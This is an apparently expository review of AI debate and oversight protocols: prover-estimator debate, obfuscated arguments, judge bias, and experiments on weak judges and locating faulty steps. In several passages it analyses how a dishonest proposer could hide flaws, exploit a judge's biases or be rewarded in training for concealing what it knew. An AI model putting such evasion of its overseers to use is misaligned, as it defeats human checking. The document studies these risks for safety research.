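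The hospital, not the proposer, has to decide whether partial success is good enough. If patients regularly move between wards, six wards on a separate system might be as dangerous as a failed migration. The plan would then still need every step to succeed, however the proposer described it.

### Checking without a rival

Chen and colleagues use a related idea to do without a rival. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction *f* of the human judgements it relies on are wrong.

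1. The AI system records every human judgement that its computation uses, and seals the record with a cryptographic code that prevents later changes.
2. It proves that its conclusion follows from the sealed record.
3. The judge opens the record at roughly 1/*f* random places and asks a person whether those judgements are right.

If more than a fraction *f* of the judgements are wrong, the judge will probably find an error. If fewer are wrong, the conclusion is correct anyway. The judge therefore doesn't need a second AI system, and doesn't have to assume that one of two debaters is honest.

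Robustness allows every judgement to be treated alike, whereas dual weights can concentrate on the ones that matter most. In the migration with four shared steps, one wrong judgement about a shared step can make the plan fail, so the plan tolerates an error rate of less than 1 in 64 and the sealed-record protocol needs at least about 64 checks. The plan's sensitivity, by contrast, is only about 12.6. Neither approach is better in every case. Chen and colleagues require a complete description of the computation at the start, while the debaters in the other protocol can work out their decomposition as they go.

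They suggest making many tasks robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and following the majority. This guards against occasional human mistakes, but the calculation for the three engineers shows why it may fail against a dishonest proposer. If every step still has to pass, two false judgements out of 192 are enough to get a flawed plan accepted, and the proposer can choose where they occur. Their opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be right, seems to have this problem.

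Another protocol from Chen and colleagues needs only one human judgement and no robustness, if the judgements follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind disagree at almost every point, so checking a random point will probably reveal a false record. Databases can be put into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards handling judgements that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

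AI systems might be able to get past the lower bound by learning how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that have to infer the judge's standards from its verdicts on a series of questions. The researchers found cases in which two cooperating debaters make at most one wrong prediction, while two opposing debaters can be wrong half the time.

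But they count wrong predictions across many questions, and their judge gives a single verdict on each whole debate. They don't reduce the number of checks that a judge and rival need to find one false claim in a large argument, so the barrier remains. If a rival learned to predict human judgements reliably, the black-box assumption would no longer hold for it, and the bound might no longer apply. No published protocol appears to use this possibility to give a guarantee for plans.

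A judge's wrong verdicts can cause more mistakes in learning through debate than in ordinary online learning, where *k* wrong verdicts add roughly *k* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that with debate, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *D*, where *D* is the most mistakes that the best predictable learner would make with a perfect judge.

### Looking instead of arguing

People can test a plan by carrying out part of it and looking at the result, which they can't do with a mathematical proof. Suppose the hospital divides the migration into four stages of 16 steps, with a checkpoint after each stage. At the first checkpoint, staff compare the copied records with the originals, and they keep using the old system until the records match.

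Before approving the plan, the judge now has to establish only that, at each stage, the checkpoint would reveal a failure and the hospital could then go back and try again, rather than that every step will work. That reduces the necessary claims from 64 to eight, so the sensitivity falls to 8 and the judge can check every claim. The judge gets a weaker assurance, though, which is that a failure will set the hospital back by no more than one stage of work.

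Checking a 64-step migration after every 16 steps can be worth the effort. If each step works 98% of the time, independently of the others, a 16-step stage works about 72% of the time. If staff can repeat a failed stage with a fresh chance of success, they will carry out about 88 steps on average to complete the migration. If they discover a failure only after step 64 and have to start again, they will carry out about 233 on average.

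Checkpoints miss flaws that nobody measures or that appear only later. Steps 12 and 50 conflict over duplicate records, but the plan would pass the first three checkpoints because the duplicates appear only in the last stage. A plan that gradually ties the hospital to one supplier could pass all four if none of them measures that dependence. A proposer that designs its own checkpoints may also choose ones its plan will pass.

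Some steps, such as wiping the old servers, can't be undone. The judge still has to rely on argument before those steps are taken, and each one adds another claim that must hold. If three of the 64 steps are irreversible, the plan's sensitivity rises from 8 to 11.

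## Letting the rival state doubts as probabilities

A rival that expects the hospital migration to fail, but can't identify where, can still estimate how likely each step is to work. In prover-estimator debate, giving these estimates is the rival's only job. The proposer has to identify which estimate is wrong, so the rival never has to choose a step to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this protocol in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026 to correct an error in its main theorem.

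### The rules of a round

The proposer first says whether its plan will work, so it can admit that the plan won't. The rival then gives a probability that the plan will work, before the rounds begin.

1. The proposer says whether the rival's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right.
2. The proposer splits the claim into *q* parts.
3. The rival says how likely each part is to be true, and how its doubts about the parts are connected.
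4. A fixed rule turns these answers into a new probability for the whole claim. The proposer's score is the gap between the new probability and the earlier estimate. It is a gain if the proposer named the right direction, a loss if it named the wrong one, and zero if it said "about right".
5. The proposer picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.

When the claim is small enough, the judge says whether it is true, and this answer replaces the new probability in the fourth step. The rival loses whatever the proposer gains.

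Suppose the rival has given steps 33 to 64 of the migration a 70% chance of working. The proposer challenges this as too low by splitting the claim into steps 33 to 48 and steps 49 to 64. If the rival now gives each part a 95% chance and treats the two as independent, their combined chance is about 90%. That contradicts the earlier 70%, so the proposer gains 0.2 times the stake for the round. If the rival instead gives each part 84%, the combined chance is about 71%, and the proposer gains almost nothing. The proposer can then pick whichever part it rates higher than the rival does and challenge that estimate in the same way.

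(The published rules use a random draw from the rival's estimates instead of the exact probability, which gives the same score on average.)

### When neither side can find the flaw

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs that neither the programmer nor a reviewer can locate.

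The simplest case is a claim with *q* parts, exactly one of which is false. If neither side has any idea which one, the rival can give each part a 1/*q* chance of being false. For a hollow 64-step plan, the rival would say that the plan is certain to fail and that each step has a 63/64 (about 98.4%) chance of working.

The proposer, who has said that the plan will work, now has to pick a step and say whether the 98.4% is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it gains 1/64 in the 63 cases out of 64 where the step is sound, and loses 63/64 in the one case where the step is bad, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, and the average is still zero.

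Splitting the steps further doesn't help the proposer. If it divides a step into 64 smaller claims in the same obscure way, the rival gives each a 1 in 4,096 chance of being false, and is usually wrong by only that much.

The rival no longer has to guess which part of the plan to dispute. It needs only general evidence that the plan will fail. The proposer can gain an advantage only by knowing more than the rival about where the flaw is.

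The protocol removes the reward for defending a flawed plan, so a system in training has no reason to learn to do it. The flaw itself stays hidden, because the judge will usually check a sound step and learn nothing about the bad one.

### Why the stakes rise

An honest proposer also needs protection from a rival that calls a sound plan bad. For this reason, the stakes grow each round by a factor of ρ, the sensitivity, and reach 1 in the last round. The proposer also collects a small opening reward if its first answer matches a random draw from the rival's first estimate. With *d* levels of splitting, this reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

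For example, the claim might be that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and the proposer correctly says that 66 do. The sensitivity is just under 4, and with ρ set to 4 and one level of splitting, the opening reward is 1/16. A dishonest rival can deny the proposer this reward by assigning the claim a probability of zero.

But the rival must then give estimates for the papers. To stay consistent, it has to say that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong in every case it considers possible, so it must give at least one paper a 26% chance or more of being wrong. The proposer picks that paper and says the rival's estimate of its soundness is too low, and the judge confirms that the paper is sound. The lie has spared the rival a loss of 1/16, or about 0.06, but caused a loss of at least 0.26.

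The same holds with more levels. If the rival's first estimate is wrong by an amount *e*, the sensitivity limit forces at least one part's estimate to be wrong by at least *e*/ρ. At the next level the error can shrink to *e*/ρ², and so on. Because the stakes grow as fast as the error can shrink, the rival loses at least *e*/ρ^*d* in total by lying, whether it keeps lying until the judge steps in or switches to honest estimates partway down. It gains at most *e*/ρ^(*d*+1) from the lie, so it loses at least ρ times what it gains.

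### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves. Completeness requires that the proposer can find a decomposition with sensitivity at most ρ at every level, and can answer every part correctly. Suppose each of these conditions holds on all but a fraction γ of questions. Then, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an honest proposer can expect a score of at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1),

however powerful the rival is.

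Soundness needs neither condition. For every strategy the proposer might use, there is a rival that keeps the proposer's average score below

*P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where *P* is the fraction of questions that the proposer answers correctly and η is a margin that can be as small as the rival's computing power allows. The rival's strategy fits in a circuit whose size is proportional to

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²,

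where *n* is the length of the question. The circuit can also consult the proposer's own strategy at every gate.

Together, the two halves reduce the proposer's reward for wrong answers. A proposer that is always right earns about 1/ρ^(*d*+1), and one that is wrong on a tenth of the questions earns about a tenth less, provided that η is much smaller than the difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if η is ε/ρ^(*d*+1) and both sides play to within η of their best, the proposer is wrong on fewer than 5ε of the questions, or fewer than 5% when ε is 1%.

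The term 2^(3*q*) limits how many parts a claim can have. It is 64 for two parts, about a billion for ten, more than 10^57 for 64, and more than 10^89 for the 99 papers. The bound covers the worst case, and a rival could probably handle a simple vote with much less computation. But the theorem is useful only when a claim is split into a few parts, and the votes that make an argument stable tend to have many.

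The margin also takes a lot of compute. If the proposer halves the 64-step plan six times, with ρ = 2 at each split, the honest score is 1/128. With ε = 1%, η is 1/12,800, and the factor 1/η² alone is about 164 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the rival's effort as comparable to the proposer's. That is fair in the sense that matters for factoring, because the effort doesn't explode as the question gets longer, but the multiple could still push it far beyond any realistic training budget.

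### Matching the truth without knowing it

The rival doesn't need to know which parts are false to do so well. Its position is similar to a weather forecaster's. If it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance, and nobody can tell in advance which of those days will be rainy, nobody can make money by betting against her.

The proof requires a similar condition, which computer scientists call outcome indistinguishability. On average over many questions, the proposer must be unable to tell answers drawn at random from the rival's probability estimates apart from the true answers. The proposer then can't reliably say which estimate is wrong or in which direction, so its expected score in every round is close to zero.

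The proof constructs such a rival for any fixed proposer:

1. Start by treating every combination of answers as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, built from the proposer's own strategy, that can tell the estimates from the truth by more than a small amount δ.
3. If there is one, shift the estimates a little in the direction that the test indicates, and look again.
4. Stop when no such test is left.

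This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess in small steps. A known bound on that method shows that the procedure must stop after a number of corrections proportional to 2^*q*/δ². The exponential factor arises because the rival keeps a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers. The finished rival consists of the starting guess and the list of corrections, and it can be fairly small because each correction uses the proposer's strategy.

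But nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction depends on the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. They proved that a good rival of moderate size exists, but training would have to find it some other way. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asked Beth Barnes whether this was why she doubted the result's practical value, but her main objection was different.

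### The error in the first preprint

The theorem in the June 2025 preprint doesn't hold as first stated. Its authors traced the error to their definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a part is true given the answers to the parts before it. They repaired the definition by using marginal probabilities instead, meaning the overall chance that each part is true.

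When doubts are connected, the rival's marginal estimates can be very different from its conditional estimates, which depend on the earlier answers. Suppose ten pieces of evidence are all sound, and the rival gives a 5% chance that all ten are wrong and a 95% chance that all ten are right. Its marginal estimate for each piece is 95%, only five points off. But given that the first piece is wrong, it puts the chance that the second is right at zero, which is 100 points off. The old definition applied only when the conditional estimates were close to the truth whatever the earlier answers were, so it didn't cover a rival like this one, but the new definition does.

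The change also removes an attractive feature of the first version, which relied on errors shrinking as they moved up the argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving explained stability in 2025 by saying that if the rival assigns 90% probability to each part, it should assign, say, 95% to the main claim. That works for a vote among independent pieces of evidence. But if the rival can say that all the evidence might fail together, 90% for each part may mean only 90% for the whole. The revised theorem therefore allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and the honest proposer's guaranteed reward shrinks accordingly.

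### Right on average

The soundness guarantee applies to the average over many questions and gives little assurance about any single plan. In the debate over the hollow migration plan, the proposer finishes slightly ahead 63 times out of 64. A judge who approved every plan whose proposer finished ahead would approve nearly all the hollow ones. The scores are useful for training, where the rare large losses cancel the frequent small gains, but a hospital should not judge its plan by one score.

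Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an average-case guarantee was probably the best achievable, but left proving this as an open problem. The newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has since improved on that guarantee.

Another limitation comes from the order of play. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here the proposer commits first, because the proof constructs the rival from the proposer's strategy. A rival that works well against one proposer may fail against the next, so the rival has to keep adapting while the proposer learns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the rival several times during training for each update to the proposer.

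An average score near 1/ρ^(*d*+1) means that training has worked and the proposer is nearly always right, but only if the rival is close to its best response. Against a weak rival, the proposer may have earned the same score by exploiting bad estimates. The developer would therefore need separate evidence that the rival is strong, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### A sound plan that nobody can defend

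Barnes called the paper's technical work impressive, but she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. She and Christiano had asked how to tell dishonest obfuscated arguments from honest arguments that are just as long and fragile. She had always considered this a problem of completeness, and had never claimed that it would be unsafe for a judge to ignore every argument that might be obfuscated.

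Brown-Cohen and Irving answer that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. If an argument is too delicate, the protocol may fail to reward an honest proposer, but it still won't reward a dishonest one on average. They also say their work offers one route to stable arguments but doesn't settle whether most questions have them. Irving replied to Barnes that he agreed.

The two sides mostly agree about what the protocol does but differ over how much of the original problem remains. The migration plan suggests that much of it does. Suppose all 64 steps are sound, the proposer presents them in a single split, and the protocol still uses ρ = 4. An honest rival says the plan will work, and the proposer collects the opening reward of 1/16. A dishonest rival says the plan is certain to fail and gives each step a 63/64 chance of working, exactly as an honest rival would for a hollow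 plan. The proposer can pick any step and correctly say that its probability is "too low", but it gains only 1/64.

The rival now does better by lying, because it loses 1/64 instead of 1/16. The proposer would then do better against this rival by agreeing that its own sound plan will fail, since it would collect the opening reward. The rival could then become honest again, so the two wouldn't necessarily settle on the wrong answer, but nothing steadily favours the right one either. If the hospital's old system is close to failing, rejecting a sound migration could itself harm patients.

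Barnes described conjunctive arguments as "out", which was accurate for the first version. That version required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its parts. The revised version allows conjunctive arguments if the protocol accounts for their sensitivity. With six halvings and ρ = 2, the honest proposer of a sound 64-step plan is guaranteed an average score of at least 1/128, while the dishonest proposer of an unsound one can expect about zero. That gap may be large enough to train on. For an argument with a million necessary claims, the guaranteed score would be about one in two million.

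As with the newer protocol, a conjunctive plan gains nothing over random checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal, compared with *q*^*d* if the rival disputes parts at random, and for a conjunctive plan ρ equals *q*. Barnes's objection therefore still seems to apply after the revision, although it now concerns how many debates training needs rather than outright exclusion.

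She saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. One is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build for most claims or because honest debaters usually have a compact and stable argument available. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also found counterexamples easy to give. For example, a system that learned to translate a language without any translated texts may translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument for the translation that a person could follow.

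She also hopes for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Someone who understands primality testing can quickly judge a proposed lemma about it, while nobody can quickly judge whether a given interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. A protocol that could detect this difference could accept some long, fragile arguments. Prover-estimator debate instead penalises fragile arguments whether or not the debaters understand them.

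Stable arguments may be hard to find outside the sciences that already pool evidence. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, much as an adviser might argue about which experiment to run next. He said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for such questions.

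### What the rival has to know

The protocol deals with flaws that neither side can find. A reader of the post asked what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the rival doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both sides can use the same heuristics, which in practice means they are the same model or very similar ones. He thinks that if the rival can also see the proposer's thoughts or context, the proposer shouldn't be able to hide things from it. He expects a proposer that is a much stronger or very different model to find arguments the rival can't defend against.

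In the migration example, suppose the proposer knows that step 41 is bad, while the rival still gives every step a 98.4% chance of being sound. The proposer can claim that the plan will work, lose the opening reward of 1/16, then pick step 41 and say "too high". The judge confirms that the step is bad, and the proposer gains 63/64. That is far more than it would have earned by admitting at the start that the plan was bad. The judge does learn about step 41, but training has rewarded the proposer for making a false claim and hiding what it knew.

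The proposer must also know the answers to the parts of its own argument, not just the conclusion. Irving said this condition rules out a kind of cheating. Algebraic methods can rewrite almost any problem so that it has plenty of independent evidence, which would make every argument look stable. But the rewritten parts may be questions no realistic system can answer.

### When the judge is biased

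Charlie Steiner, another reader, asked what happens if people make systematic mistakes, such as believing claims that sound positive and doubting claims that sound negative. The proposer writes the parts and chooses among them, so it can exploit those mistakes.

Suppose the rival correctly gives the changeover night a 50% chance of going well. The proposer says this is too low and splits the claim into reassuring statements about well-prepared staff and thoroughly tested equipment that the judge would accept. If the rival predicts the judge's reaction and gives each statement nearly 100%, its answers contradict its earlier 50%, and the proposer gains. If the rival instead keeps its figures consistent with the 50%, the proposer picks one of the statements, the judge accepts it, and the proposer still gains. Steiner concluded that the rival had no defence, because the judge's beliefs need not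 be consistent.

Irving didn't dispute this. He split the safety of such methods into two questions: whether people would reach a safe answer if they could work through every branch of the argument, allowing for small errors, and whether training by debate leads to the same answer. A systematic bias can make the full argument go wrong, however well debate training reproduces its answer. He thought some protocols might resist certain kinds of bias, but called bias a big issue that needed more work. He was particularly worried about AI systems doing safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

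Random mistakes by the judge can also do damage when a plan depends on every step. In the sound migration example, the proposer's whole advantage is the 1/64 it gains when the judge confirms a step. If the judge wrongly rejects 1.6% of sound steps, that advantage disappears, and the proposer of a sound plan earns no more than the proposer of a hollow one whose flaw nobody can find. The same error rate would hardly matter for a claim like the one about 66 papers, where the gain is 0.26.

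### A first trial with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the protocol and described this as its first complete test. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover divided the claim into parts, the estimator assigned probabilities to them, and the prover chose which part to pursue.

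Both roles started as separate copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided each final claim. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration because it was the follower. They trained it with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method.

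Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and its Brier score kept fluctuating, though perhaps a little less than without training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, so a prover that wasn't being trained would probably have behaved much the same.

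Runs using models with three and eight billion parameters were no more successful. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the middle-sized model, the parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

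Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are structural, because models can't necessarily learn from incentives that are good in theory through gradient-based training. That may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it, because their prover barely changed and so the results can't show how the incentives would affect one that learned. They also write in their abstract that agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that stayed so close to its starting point and usually lost. Small models, noisy verdicts from the judge and incoherent decompositions, all of which Guan and Hou list as problems, could explain most of the results.

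The trial also differed from the theory in that the estimator learned from labels that the larger models supplied for the claims in the debates. Debate is meant for situations where nobody has reliable labels for the claims in the middle of an argument, so the rival has to learn from the scores alone. The estimator therefore had an easier task than it would in real use, and it still didn't become well calibrated.

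The trial also did not test obfuscated arguments. The debates were shallow, none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, and the paper reports training measurements rather than the accuracy of final answers. Guan and Hou suggest working up to such a test. They would begin with final claims that a program can check exactly, then train the estimator on a fixed set of coherent claims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then train both models together. They would test deep arguments with hidden flaws last.

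## What experiments show about finding the faulty step

Guan and Hou's debates were too shallow to show whether a model can find a flaw in a long argument. Research on AI agents provides more direct evidence. In this research, a model reads the record of a failed task and has to name the step that caused the failure.

A diffuse flaw is much easier to detect than to locate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. It also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. If the proposer and the rival are copies of one model, making that model more capable strengthens both, and it isn't obvious which gains more.

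### Known failures, unknown steps

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 records of AI agents working together on a research question and failing. They told the models they tested that each task had failed and asked only which agent was responsible and at which step.

An error counted as decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualified, the earliest counted. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the records, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

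Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the mistake: giving it the whole record at once, going through the record step by step until it identified a mistake, and repeatedly having it identify which half contained the mistake. The table shows how often each method found the decisive step.

| Method | Short records, right answer given | Short records, no answer given | Longer records, right answer given | Longer records, no answer given |
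|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole record | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The short records had at most ten steps. Without the right answer to the research question, every method did worse on them than guessing. With it, two of the methods beat guessing, but on the longer records the answer made little difference. (Zhang and colleagues write that it helped every method in every case, which their own figures contradict.)

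The halving method is especially relevant to debate because the model must choose which half of the record contains the faulty step, as a rival does in a recursive debate. Random guessing was right 4.2% of the time on the longer records, the same rate as for a 24-step record. Halving 24 steps takes four or five choices, so a success rate of 6.9% implies that the model picked the right half about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. This estimate is rough because the method succeeded on only four of the 58 longer records.

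Accuracy also fell as records got longer, and all three methods were close to 0% on records of 93 to 130 steps. But the models often came close to the decisive step when they missed it. When GPT-4o read the whole record, its answer was within five steps of the decisive one 43% of the time. A rival that could narrow the hospital plan to such an 11-step range would save the judge a lot of work.

The guesses were also more accurate in aggregate. All three methods attributed more failures to the web-browsing agent than to any other agent, and it did cause the most. Similarly, a rival might know only that when hospital migrations fail, it is usually during data conversion.

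In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find and classify every error in a record. Their 148 records of web research and software repair contain 841 errors, and many were too long for some of the models to read in full. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right place for 55% of the errors in web research and 24% of those in software repair. It got both the place and the type right for 18% and 5%.

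The *TRAIL* results also hint at a gap between detecting a fault and locating it. Each model gave every record an overall score, which Deshpande and colleagues compared with human scores. On software repair, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ones, but it located only 24% of the errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar gap on web research, with a correlation of 0.74 and 20% of the errors located. But the pattern isn't general, since OpenAI's o3 had a weaker correlation of 0.45 and located 54%. The software sample was also small, with only about 30 records.

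*TRAIL* rarely tests whether a model reports faults in sound work, because all but four of its records contain an error. Many of the errors are also minor. Around 42% are formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. Deshpande and colleagues also encouraged some errors by limiting how much an agent could write.

### Better maps of a failed task

These results come from models more than a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do. Methods for searching a record have also improved. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps, then rechecks the steps around the one it first identifies as faulty. It reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on Zhang and colleagues' records, using three different models.

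*DeFA* (2026) draws a graph of how an error spreads. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compares two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. Both the method and the human experts identified step 16 as the faulty step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a model writes rules that a correct run should obey. AgentRx then checks every step against those rules and passes the results to a judge.

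Researchers can also train a model to find the faulty step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained on about 2,500 failures with the faulty steps already marked. The paper's own method uses no such labels. It scores every step and picks the lowest-scoring one as the faulty step.

Finding the faulty step remains an unsolved problem. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) reports that model judges may be unreliable over long records and that step labels are costly and often ambiguous. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) measures accuracy in identifying the agent and the step separately, because a model can blame the right agent for the wrong step.

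### Why a failure record differs from a plan

All these methods look for a decisive step, which suits only some of the defects a plan can have. Suppose each of the 64 steps in the hospital migration has a 2% risk of failing. If the migration fails, an expert will find the failed step in the record and mark it as decisive. But that step was no riskier than the other 63, and a second attempt might fail at a different one.

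When steps 12 and 50 conflict, changing either one would fix the plan. The earliest-error rule selects step 12, although adding a check at step 50 may be the more natural repair. A benchmark of failed plans would never include a plan that slowly makes the hospital dependent on its supplier, because that plan doesn't fail.

A record of a plan being carried out also contains evidence such as error messages, empty search results and the wrong final answer. A rival judging a plan beforehand sees only what the proposer intends to do. Criticizing a plan at that stage is probably harder than reading a record of what went wrong, and none of these benchmarks tests it.

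The errors in these records were mostly accidental, but a proposer in training can learn to produce flaws that its rival misses. Suppose 50 out of 100 plans have a fatal flaw, and the rival finds 90% of these flaws. If the hospital accepts every plan in which the rival finds nothing, it accepts 50 sound plans and the five whose flaws the rival missed. If acceptance earns reward, training also reinforces whatever those five plans have in common. Flaws that the rival misses could then become more frequent, even while it still finds 90% of accidental ones.

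### One critique of a short answer

Debate experiments in 2026 instead measured whether a rival's criticism helps a weak judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May, used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

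The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution and nobody replies. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no clear difference for the other two pairs. Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

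The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its critiques. The judges that gained nothing checked less when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of them, gpt-oss-20B, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

In June, the same team added maths problems and reported gains for debate over consultancy in five of eight pairings (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*). The June data overlap with the May data, so this isn't an independent replication. The macro-F1 scores also allow a comparison with a judge who sees the solution but no argument.

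| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
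| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate is noticeably better than showing the solution alone in only four of the eight rows. For gpt-oss on maths, debate beats consultancy mainly because consultancy's one-sided argument misleads the judge.

A commenter objected that a judge who divides its verdicts more evenly will score higher on macro-F1, even if it is only guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the five pairings that gained. That answers most of the objection, though the smallest gain is modest. The commenter also said the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates weren't adversarial.

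Elasky and colleagues' finding about wrong critics matters more for diffuse flaws. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right about a program and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because the problems that fool a critic are harder. But the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdicts without checking them, and a judge that does this can't tell an honest warning from an empty one.

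Obfuscation had little chance to appear in either experiment. A critic can check a whole contest program or puzzle grid and can often show the judge an input or a square where the solution fails. The maths solutions may have been longer, but no debater had to divide one into a tree of smaller claims. The May paper says that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to its protocol because the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal. That is a poor description of work on recursive debate, but the conclusion seems right. The paper mentions long-horizon planning as a motivation but does not test it.

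### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges gained more from debate than most model judges did. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The human experiments had 507 participants.

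Accuracy among people judging alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, so a low starting point was likely. Even so, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and it is well below the 90% that Barnes's team required. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. However, their test gives a *p*-value of 1.0 for that change, so it is not evidence of a benefit.

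Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a whole debate was at most 600 words, far too short for an obfuscated argument with dozens of supporting claims. The experiment is better evidence about whether people will change their minds than about whether they can judge a long plan.

### When the proposer learns what the judge accepts

Experiments that select or train proposers bear more directly on the danger that flaws survive because nobody catches them. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training on 28 problems in programming, logic and formal mathematics. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, then calculated which ones a proposer would choose if it were selecting for a weaker judge's approval.

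On the programming problems, choosing solutions that the judge rated highly raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, because it selected for flaws the judge missed. Adding a critic removed this effect. The proposer won less often, and more solutions were correct. A further rebuttal by the proposer helped in programming and logic but made the formal proofs less accurate.

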